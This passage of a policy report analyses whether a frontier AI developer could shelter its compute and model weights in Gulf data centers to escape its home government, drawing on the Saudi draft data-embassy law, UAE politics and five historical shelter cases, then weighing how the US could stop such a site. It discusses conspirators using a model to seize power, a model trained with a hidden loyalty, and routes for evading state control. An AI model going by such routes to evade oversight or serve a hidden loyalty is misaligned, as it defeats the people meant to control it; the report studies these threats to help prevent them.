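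A frontier developer would be most interested in an extended hub, since it could run its own machines there. But an American developer would first need the United States to sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia and vouch for the company. American law would then govern the company's services inside the hub. Both conditions make the hub a poor choice for a developer trying to escape American control.

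A virtual hub needs no such agreement, but an American customer's content there would be subject to American court orders. According to *KSA*, a note for the law firm Bird & Bird (O'Connell, 2025), the draft would let courts in the customer's home country order the production, disclosure or preservation of the customer's content. Saudi Arabia can ignore American court orders without such a law, but under the draft its authorities would help to enforce final orders unless the Kingdom's vital interests were at stake.

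The developer might get around this by setting up a subsidiary in a third country that Saudi Arabia had approved and making the subsidiary the customer. That country's courts would then have exclusive jurisdiction over the weights, and an American order would have no special force in Riyadh. The scheme would still need Saudi goodwill, because the draft lets the Kingdom act against content that could harm any other state or interfere in its internal affairs, a description that fits a plot to seize the American government.

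The Saudi cabinet could also cancel any hub on grounds of national security. Virtual hubs would then keep their legal protection for 120 days, and the other two kinds would keep it for a period set by the agreement between the states, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025). The 120 days are meant to give customers time to move their data elsewhere. Conspirators might use that time for other purposes, but a government worried enough to cancel a hub would probably cut its power before the period ended.

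The draft has not become law, as far as public sources show. The consultation closed on May 14, 2025. A year later, the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) still described it as a draft, and *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS, says it is not in force.

The draft may be delayed partly because it has lost some of its purpose. Analysts told Computer Weekly in 2025 that the law was meant to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted American chips, and Nvidia then announced a first delivery of 18,000 without the law in place. According to EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, Bloomberg had pointed out that data embassies could let the United States control computing power in Saudi Arabia and so keep it from China. On that reading, Saudi Arabia was offering the United States jurisdiction in exchange for chips.

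The World Economic Forum reports that a Bahraini law already lets foreign states apply their own laws to designated cloud services, subject to case-by-case approval, and that data in Bahrain can remain under Swiss law. In the UAE, G42 sells what it calls Digital Embassies to governments that want to run AI abroad. Dayanand's *G42 unveils Digital Embassies to let nations deploy AI with full control* quotes the company as tying the offer to agreements between governments.

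A developer could in theory find a small state willing to act as its guest country without questioning it. But the Gulf host would then have to put that state's wishes ahead of Washington's, and no legal text could force it to. A data embassy is safe only as long as the host respects it, because the host controls the site's road access, power supply and policing.

### Whether a Gulf government would defy Washington

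The UAE depends on the United States for its defence. American troops are stationed at Al Dhafra, the United States is its largest supplier of arms, and its best missile defences, Patriot and THAAD, are American. Iran has been attacking the UAE since the war began in February 2026, so this would be an especially bad time to lose American support.

The UAE also needs American chips. In return for access to them, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to The Straits Times. The United States could now freeze those investments, along with the Emirati funds' other American holdings.

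However, some of the UAE's ties to Washington may lead it to expect leniency, because it has received a lot and given little in return. Just Security reports that Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The Commerce Department later approved the first large chip exports to G42. The article doesn't show that the purchase led to the approvals, and it names rewarding a close and vocal supporter in the war with Iran as a second motive for the July 2026 export rule. It reports finding no new security commitments by the UAE in return for the rule.

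But the tie to the Trump family connects the UAE to only one president. It might discourage him from punishing the UAE over a dispute with a technology company. It would also give Abu Dhabi a reason to expose the plot if it were aimed at his government.

Emirati investment in AI companies has a similar double effect. Any regional fund that joined the OpenAI financing round described by Lee would want the company to survive. But if OpenAI broke with the American government, it would lose its accounts, most of its chips and nearly all of its market value, so a fund that cares about returns would do best to prevent the break or help end it quickly.

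Judging by its record, the UAE will refuse American demands, or quietly go back on a promise, when it can bear the consequences, but will give way when it wants something only the United States can supply. In December 2021 it suspended talks on a $23 billion purchase of F-35 fighter jets and other arms over American conditions that reportedly included removing the Chinese company Huawei from its telephone networks. At about the same time it halted work on a suspected Chinese military facility near Abu Dhabi after American officials objected, though leaked American intelligence later suggested that the work had resumed. By contrast, the Emirati AI company G42 said in early 2024 that it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it two months later.

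None of those disputes was nearly as serious as sheltering people who were trying to overthrow the American government. If Washington had convincing evidence of such a plot, the UAE would very probably close the site, possibly within hours. Its response is harder to predict if the evidence is thin. Suppose Washington issued an order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026, requiring OpenAI to stop work in Abu Dhabi over a safety problem that the company considered minor. The UAE could reasonably see this as another quarrel between a company and an administration, and keep the chips running for its own customers while the lawyers argued. Conspirators would want the UAE to see their case as the same kind of quarrel for as long as possible.

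A host might also knowingly defy Washington if its rulers believed that the developer's model would soon make them too strong to punish. They would be risking a great deal on a technology they couldn't fully judge, with American troops nearby. Still, this becomes more likely as models become more capable, and a ruler who thought this way would want to own the model, not necessarily to protect the people who brought it.

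### Protecting the buildings

A host state has to protect a data center physically as well as legally. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. According to Amazon's statement in Fortune (2026), drones directly hit two in the UAE, and a drone that landed nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

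Cloud companies divide each region into zones so that if one fails, the others keep running. The Iranian drone attack took two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region offline at once, according to Tom's Hardware (*Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). The Uptime Institute, a data center advisory group cited in the article, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size. Kahn (2026) reports that the outages disrupted banking and payments. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

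In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location. A ceasefire followed but broke down, and in July Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. The Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the company's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

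*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months after the first strikes, Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline and the company could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had moved their work to other regions by restoring backups or copying what they could still reach. If a missile hit a developer's building in Abu Dhabi, the developer could likewise recover its weights from a copy kept elsewhere, but it would lose the chips and, after a break with Washington, couldn't easily replace them.

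The strikes have changed the plans for the 5-gigawatt campus. The original design put everything on one site of 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. Officials now expect to spread most of it across the UAE, according to sources in The Straits Times, and are considering these protections:

- underground halls, with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains
- missile and drone interceptors and electronic jamming
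- blast-resistant concrete
- backup power and cooling

The first phase would stay near Al Dhafra, with some added air defense. The plan may not be final, and G42 said only that work was progressing as planned.

A site built to survive Iranian missiles would also be harder for any other attacker to destroy, including the United States. But even if the chips are buried out of reach, an attacker can still hit the cables that bring in power or the cooling equipment at the surface. A 200-megawatt data center needs that equipment because it turns nearly all of its electricity into heat.

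Dispersal has a drawback for developers too. Many small sites work well for running copies of a finished model, but training a single model across them is harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly over long distances.

The UAE has bought some missile defences from South Korea, but its active defence still depends on the United States, which resupplies its American systems. A long war uses up interceptors quickly, so Abu Dhabi would be asking Washington for more while hiding a rebel company from it.

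The war has also made the Gulf a more expensive place to build. Before it, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center, slightly less than the two years Just Security gives for the United States. The Just Security article assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. On those assumptions, returns are likely to fall below American ones. For Stargate UAE, which costs $30 billion to $38 billion depending on the estimate, the insurance alone would cost $150 million to $190 million a year.

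But companies haven't left. At the end of August, Amazon said it would still open its first Saudi cloud region in December and provide up to 50 megawatts for an AI zone with Humain by 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

### The obsolescing bargain

Even a host that kept out both Washington and Iran could turn on the company itself. The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how this happens in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his book about multinational companies. Before a company develops a mine or an oil field abroad, it can choose among countries, so a government that wants the investment has to offer good terms. Once the company has spent the money, it can't move the mine or oil field. The risk of finding nothing has passed, and local people have learned some of the work. The government can then raise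 taxes, demand a share or seize the whole operation. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain because the original terms go out of date as soon as the investment is made.

In spring 1951, Iran's parliament nationalised the oil industry despite an agreement with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company that ran until 1993. The British government held a majority in the company, which had built the world's largest oil refinery at Abadan. The last British staff left that October.

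Iran now had the refinery but struggled to sell the oil. Britain organised a boycott, and production fell from 242 million barrels in 1950 to about 11 million in 1952. In 1953 Britain and the United States helped overthrow Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddegh, and a year later the company returned with a 40% share of a new consortium.

The company got something back because its home government fought for it. A developer that had defied its home government would have nobody to organise a similar boycott. It could sue the host or ask for arbitration, but it would be a fugitive, and Washington would also want to seize the property it was trying to protect.

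A foreign company probably loses bargaining power to its host state more slowly in AI than in oil. Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on manufacturing subsidiaries in a 1987 study and did not find the same steady loss of power. A factory that depends on its parent company for new technology is worth much less to a government that seizes it. A frontier model is an extreme case, since it falls behind within months and has to be replaced by a newer one. As long as OpenAI is in good standing at home, the UAE would gain little by seizing a cluster, because it would lose access to OpenAI's future models.

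G42 has also sunk much of its own money into Stargate UAE. If OpenAI moved its work to Texas, G42 would have to find another tenant for a data center designed around one customer, so OpenAI has a fairly strong bargaining position in normal times.

If OpenAI broke with Washington, its leaders would immediately lose their leverage over the host state, and the host would know it. They could no longer move to Texas, or to any country that would extradite them to the United States. They would have no other large cluster, no supply of new chips and no bank willing to risk dealing with them. Vernon argued that foreign investors lose leverage once they have built facilities they can't move, but these investors would lose it when they became fugitives.

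### What the host would ask for

The UAE would probably demand the weights first. G42 can already use OpenAI's models as a customer, but with its own copy of the weights, the UAE could run the models for its army, intelligence services and ministries without anyone's permission. Encrypted memory might stop G42's technicians from reading the weights off the machines, but it would not help much if the people who held the keys lived in Abu Dhabi on Emirati visas, because the government could pressure them to hand over the keys.

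Saudi Arabia used such power over individuals in November 2017, when it detained hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh, and released most after they agreed to hand over money or property. Foreign executives would be easier to pressure than Saudi princes because they would have nowhere else to go.

The host might next ask for control over what the model does. Running the cluster for the leaders' private purposes would expose the UAE to American retaliation, so its rulers would want to know those purposes and have a veto. They would also have to consider their own safety, because a model that could help a few people take over the United States could presumably help the same people take over a country of about ten million, and they would already be inside it. A prudent ruler would put officers in the control room or refuse to host the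 cluster.

The developer's staff would still have some bargaining power, because the host couldn't easily replace them. Just Security cites an estimate that about 15% of the UAE's AI workforce was educated in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. If foreign engineers refused to work or fled the war, G42 would struggle to keep a large cluster running, let alone train a better model on it.

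The developer could also have trained a hidden loyalty into the model, of the kind Forethought warns about. The host might then seize the weights and use them in its ministries without knowing about that loyalty. This would give the developer an advantage, but a host that suspected it would be even less willing to let the developer's staff work unsupervised.

### One sovereign in place of another

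A developer that moves its computing from Virginia to Abu Dhabi is still subject to a government that can send police or cut off its power. The US government answers to courts and voters, and the company can challenge its orders, as Anthropic's customers did in June. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls the developer's landlord, is also a senior member of the government. A company that lost his favour would have little chance in an Emirati court.

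The company gains the time it takes two governments to agree. That might be only a few hours if the UAE sided with Washington at once, or weeks or months if it stalled. Weeks or months may be all the time conspirators need.

For longer protection, they would have to give up much of what they hoped to win. A host that knowingly sheltered them for a year would want the weights, a veto over their use and a share in whatever power they gained. Its rulers could also hand them over to Washington at any point, perhaps in exchange for fighter jets or chips, and keep a copy of the model.

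## Earlier attempts to shelter assets in another country

No frontier AI developer is known to have tried to use the Gulf to evade its home government. Other companies have put money, servers or factories under a foreign state's protection, and in four of the five cases below that protection failed. In the fifth, China has so far kept the Chinese plants of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia beyond the reach of Dutch courts.

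### Swiss bank secrecy and UBS

A Swiss law of 1934 made it a crime for bankers to reveal their clients' accounts. For decades, Americans who used banks in Zurich or Geneva to hide money from the US tax authorities ran little risk of discovery, because American investigators couldn't search a Swiss bank.

American authorities could, however, threaten a Swiss bank that did a lot of business in the United States, as UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, did. In July 2008 an American court let the tax authorities demand the names of UBS's American clients with secret accounts. Crook reports in *Swiss Bank settles U.S. tax charges* that a grand jury indicted a senior UBS official that November. UBS lost 19.7 billion Swiss francs in 2008, as FinanceAsia reported, and the Swiss state had to rescue it that October. Criminal charges against the bank itself might have caused it to collapse.

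In February 2009 UBS admitted helping Americans hide accounts and agreed to pay $780 million. According to the US Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the Swiss financial regulator ordered the bank to hand over the names and account details of some of these clients, and UBS agreed to do so immediately. Switzerland, the host state, thus lifted the secrecy itself about seven months after the American court's decision.

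The other names took longer to obtain. The US government sued for information on as many as 52,000 accounts, and Switzerland replied that UBS couldn't comply without breaking Swiss law. In August 2009 the two governments settled on about 4,450 accounts. A Swiss court then objected, and the deal went ahead only after the Swiss parliament approved it in June 2010. By November 2009, about 14,700 Americans with secret accounts at UBS and elsewhere had come forward without waiting to find out whether their names were on a list. They kept most of their money, but they owed back taxes and a penalty of 20% of the account's highest value, under terms published by the US Department of Justice.

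Some UBS clients moved to Wegelin, a much smaller Swiss bank founded in 1741. Wegelin had no branches outside Switzerland and believed this put it beyond American reach. But it needed an account at another bank to handle dollars, and it had one with UBS in Connecticut. American prosecutors seized more than $16 million from that account in 2012. Wegelin pleaded guilty in January 2013 and closed.

### HavenCo on Sealand

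Sealand is a Second World War anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) recounts how American entrepreneurs started a company called HavenCo there in 2000. They planned to host other people's data on servers that no government could censor or seize.

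No state recognised Sealand, and Britain's territorial waters had extended past it since 1987. The British government could have sent a police boat but never needed to. Within about two years, Sealand's rulers had taken over the business. Ryan Lackey, one of the business's founders, said they had locked him out and "nationalised" it. They ran it with little technical skill, and by 2006 Sealand's hosting was in a London data center, within easy reach of British police.

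HavenCo's founders had left the Caribbean island of Anguilla partly because they worried about its law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV* points out that no company's property is secure if the local government can change the rules at will. One family governed Sealand, and HavenCo had no independent court to turn to there. Asking a British court for help would have meant accepting the authority HavenCo had set out to avoid.

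HavenCo's other problems included few customers and poor internet connections, and Grimmelmann found it hard to name a single cause of its failure. In *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he concluded that the company took law itself too much for granted while trying to undermine other countries' laws.

### FTX in the Bahamas

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, soon after the country passed a law to attract such companies. Its American founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, lived in Nassau with several senior staff. Most customers were outside the United States, but the group also had an American exchange and American investors.

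In November 2022 customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars that FTX didn't have. On November 10 the Bahamian securities regulator froze the assets of the local subsidiary and had a court appoint a liquidator. The next day Bankman-Fried handed control to an American restructuring specialist, John Ray, who put more than 100 FTX companies into bankruptcy in Delaware. The Bahamian liquidator and Ray's team, each under a different court, now both claimed the group's property.

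The Bahamian regulator acted first on the digital assets, and on November 12 it had FTX's remaining cryptocurrency under local control transferred to its own wallets. Ray's team called the transfer unauthorised and said that Bankman-Fried and another founder had helped with it. The regulator valued the transferred assets at $3.5 billion, while the American managers valued them at about $300 million because most of them were FTX's own nearly worthless token.

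The two sides agreed to cooperate in January 2023, after two months of public argument, and settled the main dispute that December. Customers of the international exchange could then claim through either country on similar terms. Ray's team ran most of the recovery, and repayments began in early 2025.

The authorities dealt with Bankman-Fried much faster. Bahamian police arrested him at the United States' request on December 12, 2022, a month after FTX collapsed. He agreed to extradition and was in New York nine days after his arrest. An American court sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

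FTX had gone to the Bahamas for friendly regulation, but the authorities stopped being accommodating once the company's money was gone. The case also shows that a host country can quickly take a digital asset when the people with the passwords live there.

### Manus in Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In summer 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company for more than $2 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*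 (2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce said in early January that it would examine Meta's acquisition of the AI firm Manus. In March, media reports said Beijing had barred two of the founders from leaving China, according to The Peninsula's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). On April 27, the country's planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw. This was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector, according to Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

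Meta said it had followed the law, then began to undo the purchase. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). By early September the founding team was running an independent company again (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026). In October Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, and China's Tencent also took part (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026).

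The reversal took about eight months. China had no power to enforce its order in Singapore or California, but it could apply pressure. If the reports are right, it had two of the founders within its borders. Meta also had a lot to lose in China. Its social networks are blocked there, but Chinese advertisers brought in about $18 billion in 2024, or 11% of its revenue. Meta hasn't said that this decided the matter. Singapore's government isn't known to have resisted, and it had little reason to quarrel with Beijing over a start-up that had been there for less than a year.

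Meta gave up ownership of Manus, as China had ordered, but China couldn't be sure that Meta had kept nothing. *AI startup Manus to go independent again as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) reports that Manus deleted some users' data from the months under Meta. Meta's engineers, however, would still know what they had learned about the product. Similarly, a government that ordered the return of model weights couldn't be sure that no hidden copies remained.

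### Nexperia's two halves

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its factories in Hamburg and Manchester build components on silicon wafers, which other plants cut into chips, package and test. The largest of these plants, in Dongguan in southern China, handled about 70% of Nexperia's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020, and Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

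The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025, American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia could lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). On September 29, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was extending Entity List restrictions to companies mostly owned by a listed firm.

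The Dutch government acted the next day. It accused Zhang of improperly moving technology, money and other assets to a foreign entity (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Using emergency powers for the first time since 1952, it gave itself the right to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. In October, in a case brought by company officials, a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech still owned the shares but had lost its voting majority (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*).

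China retaliated within four days of the Dutch order by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants (Caixin Global, *China hits Nexperia with export curbs after Netherlands freezes assets*, 2025). Carmakers soon ran short of parts. On October 27, Honda halved production at an Ontario plant (Caixin Global, *China Netherlands tussle over Nexperia threatens global auto supply chain*, 2025). China began exempting some of the chips in November, and on November 19 the Dutch minister suspended the order, describing China's steps as a show of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia.

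By then the Dutch headquarters had lost control of the company's five Chinese subsidiaries. The Chinese plants could no longer get the wafers they needed from Europe, and the European factories could no longer use the Chinese plants they relied on.

Both sides have since been working to fill the gaps in their own supply chains. The Chinese side started looking for local wafers in late 2025 and had begun early production with them by August 2026. Its head expects to make its three main product lines without foreign suppliers by the end of the year. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring outside manufacturers, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

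The courts have not settled who controls Nexperia. In August, at Wingtech's request, a Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan ($315 million) of Nexperia's assets and its shares in the five subsidiaries, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and others for $2 billion, according to Li (2026), *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*. On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its claims in China or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech answered that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

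Both sides have suffered financially as a result. Nexperia booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, more than half its revenue, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech lost 623 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after a profit of 1.5 billion yuan a year earlier.

More than fourteen months after the Dutch order, court-appointed officials run Nexperia outside China, while Wingtech runs Nexperia's Chinese plants. An American developer that tried to dismiss rebellious managers in Abu Dhabi could end up like Nexperia's headquarters, with a good legal claim to a site whose staff no longer follow its orders.

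### Why the Chinese shelter held

The times in the table run from the first serious legal or political move against the company, except HavenCo's, which run from its launch.

| Shelter | Could the host hit back? | Weak point | Were the key people within reach? | Time until it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, for UBS's clients | Only a little | The bank's American business | Yes, most clients lived in the United States | 7 months to the first names |
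| Sealand, for HavenCo | No | The host itself | Yes, on the host's platform | About 2 years |
| Bahamas, for FTX | No | No money left, and an extradition treaty | Yes, in Nassau | Under a week for the assets, a month for the founder |
| Singapore, for Manus | Not known to have tried | Founders in China, and Meta's Chinese advertisers | Reportedly, two founders | 4 months to the order, 8 to independence |
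| China, for Nexperia's Chinese plants | Yes | European wafers | No, Wingtech's leadership was in China | Still standing after 14 months |

China is by far the strongest of these hosts. Its export ban disrupted car factories on another continent within a month, and the Netherlands had no comparable way to hurt China. Switzerland was rich, stable and proud of its banking law, but it couldn't do much damage to the United States and badly needed to keep UBS from failing.

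The UAE's position looks more like Switzerland's than China's. It could retaliate by withdrawing investments from American companies or restricting use of the Al Dhafra air base, but it depends on the United States for its defence and chips. China's leverage over Nexperia, by contrast, came from work that Nexperia's customers needed.

Exposure to the home state's markets mattered almost as much as the host's strength. The American and Chinese governments each pressed a large company that could comply and had much more to lose by refusing, without sending officials into a vault in Zurich or into Meta's offices. At Stargate UAE, that company would be Oracle. Wegelin's fate suggests that a small Emirati bank could safely pay a fugitive developer's bills only if it avoided dollar accounts at foreign banks as well as American branches.

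Cutting off outside supplies is less effective than the failed attempts suggest if the host country has a large industry of its own. The Chinese half of Nexperia took most of a year to begin producing chips with local wafers, and it could do so because Chinese companies already knew how to make the wafers. No Emirati company can make a substitute for Nvidia's chips, so a developer in Abu Dhabi who was cut off from new ones would have to rely mostly on those already installed.

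The risk to the people involved is the easiest to misjudge. Bankman-Fried was in American custody within six weeks of FTX's bankruptcy, though his assets took years to sort out. Raoul Weil, the UBS official indicted in 2008, avoided arrest for five years, until Italian police caught him at a hotel in Bologna. An American jury later acquitted him. Zhang lost his job in Nijmegen, but the Dutch court cannot remove Wingtech's managers in Dongguan. A developer's leaders would be safest if they moved to the host country before the break with their home state and never left.

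### How much time the shelters bought

Most of the shelters that failed still lasted for months. If a developer's leaders needed only a few weeks, the protection that UBS's clients had in 2008 would have been enough, and so would Manus's. FTX is the exception, because the host country itself wanted to secure the assets and began doing so within days.

Conspirators could probably expect shorter delays than these. The American government had been losing tax revenue to Switzerland for decades and could wait another year for a list of names. China faced no emergency over Manus. Governments move faster when they are frightened, as the Dutch did when they thought Nexperia's technology was leaving the country. A US president who believed that a model in Abu Dhabi was helping to overthrow the government would be unlikely to spend seven months negotiating, as the American government did with the Swiss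 bank.

Delays also depend on whether the host benefits from stalling. In early 2009 Switzerland benefited from giving in, because refusing might have led to the collapse of UBS. China benefited from holding out over Nexperia, and a Gulf ruler who expected to obtain a frontier model might hold out too.

### Where the comparison fails

None of these companies had a technology that might shift power between states. Nexperia's chips are mostly simple products that matter because carmakers need enormous numbers of them. Manus attracted great interest but relied heavily on other companies' models. No host could hope to become too strong to punish by sheltering one of the five, and the home states did not fear that their governments would fall if they failed to stop one. With a frontier model, both sides would have more reason to take risks. The home state might use force early, and the host might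 accept sanctions that would have made Switzerland negotiate within a week.

The companies also mostly wanted to stay in business, and UBS and Meta had other customers to protect. Threats that worked on a bank's directors might only lead conspirators to act faster.

Model weights are also easier to copy than a factory. Only one side can control a factory in Dongguan, so each half of Nexperia had to rebuild what it had lost. If a developer split in the same way, both halves could have the full model on the first day. The American half would still have far more chips and researchers, but recovering its own copy would not stop the other half from using the model.

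The five cases also can't be used to estimate a success rate. This report includes them because each shows a different way a shelter can succeed or fail, and because enough about the disputes was public to follow them. Successful shelters are harder to study, since a company that keeps its assets out of a government's reach may never appear in a court record. Swiss bank secrecy would have looked like a success in 2007, after more than seventy years.

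## Stopping a company whose computers lie in several countries

Suppose American officers have taken over a developer's data centers in the United States, but part of its compute is still running at a site in Abu Dhabi. The US government could ask the UAE to shut the site down, pressure the UAE to do so, sabotage the site, send in soldiers, or bomb it. Each step needs less help from the UAE than the one before and does more damage to the alliance.

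The Abu Dhabi example is still hypothetical. By September 2026 OpenAI had not signed a lease for its part of the campus there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Tom's Hardware article *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

### Asking and pressing the host

If the host country agrees to help, the legal problem goes away, because its own police can enter the building or it can invite American officers in. Asking would do almost no harm to the alliance, but it would mean giving up secrecy, since the United States would have to show its evidence to a government whose national security adviser controls the building's owner.

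Requests to foreign governments can stop a company's computers very fast, even in several countries at once. Megaupload was a file-sharing company registered in Hong Kong, with servers in the United States, the Netherlands and Canada and a founder, Kim Dotcom, who lived in New Zealand. In January 2012 American prosecutors charged it with large-scale copyright piracy. Police carried out searches in the United States and eight other countries, the site went offline, and New Zealand officers arrested Dotcom and three colleagues, but Dotcom then fought extradition for more than twelve years. The foreign governments that helped had no stake in Megaupload, whereas the UAE has a large one in Stargate.

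If the UAE refused, Washington's next step would be to pressure it. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force, so Washington may threaten to stop chip deliveries but may not threaten missile strikes. Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* gives an example of an unlawful threat. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, President Trump and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the remaining Venezuelan government to obey Washington or face military action.

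Economic pressure is much easier to defend. International law forbids states from coercing one another over matters that each may decide freely, such as its political system. But in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo as a breach of that rule.

The United States has used this kind of pressure on close allies. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in November 1956 to retake the Suez Canal, the United States refused to support the falling pound and held up a loan that Britain needed. Britain accepted a ceasefire within about a day of its main landing, and its last troops left before Christmas. The alliance with Britain recovered quickly, but France concluded that it could not rely on the United States and continued developing its own nuclear weapons.

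The UAE depends on the United States for defence about as heavily as Britain depended on it for money during the 1956 Suez crisis, so similar American pressure on the UAE would probably work. But although Britain agreed to a ceasefire within a day, it took almost seven weeks to withdraw from Egypt, and a similar delay would give conspirators time to do a lot.

### Sabotage

Sabotage would let the home state act without the host's consent, and perhaps no one could prove who was responsible. The sabotage would still violate the host's sovereignty. If it destroyed equipment, many lawyers would also call it a use of force, even if the attack came through a computer network.

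Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known precedent. It destroyed about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never admitted it. Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching. A developer cut off from new chips would find it much harder than Iran did to replace what it lost.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, bases a theory of deterrence on the sabotage of data centers. It assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligent AI could overpower every other state. Its rivals could not trust any promise it made, so they would disable the project before it succeeded, first by covert means and as a last resort with missiles. Since every state would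 expect this, none would dare to try for dominance. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such projects are easy to attack because frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most developers have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

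The theory is about rival great powers, and its critics have mostly addressed that case. Several of their objections are much weaker when a government wants to stop one of its own companies in a friendly country.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China cannot credibly threaten to attack each other's AI sites, because neither could hit hundreds of sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A developer in the Gulf would have one or a few large sites, and the UAE has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

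Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that AI development has no clear red line, because a rival approaches superintelligence in small steps, none of which looks like a reason for war. A company that ignores a shutdown order, however, has crossed a fairly clear line. Until then, the home state has the same problem, because a company's preparations to defy it look like ordinary work.

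Wildeford and Delaney also object that an attacker may destroy one data center only for the work to continue at another. This objection is more serious here, because if a developer has copies of its model in three countries, sabotage in Abu Dhabi may just move the work to another of them.

A state with poor information could also miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns. The article's example of a miss is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which surprised senior officials of two American administrations. The American government can learn far more about an American company than a foreign one, through the company's employees, its cloud providers and government inspectors. It would lose most of these sources at a foreign site once the conspirators had sent the Americans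 home.

The threat of sabotage is also a doubtful deterrent. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND pointed out that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that escalating sabotage would still slow the project and force its leaders to spend money on protection. Conspirators who expect prison if they stop have even less reason to give up than a state does. The host is easier to deter, because it could lose a site worth more than $30 billion and its survival doesn't depend on the conspiracy.

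If the UAE traced the sabotage to Washington, it would probably expel Oracle's staff, who are the home state's best peaceful means of switching off the machines. The damage to the alliance would also extend beyond this site, and other governments would ask whether American cloud companies might sabotage machines on their territory too.

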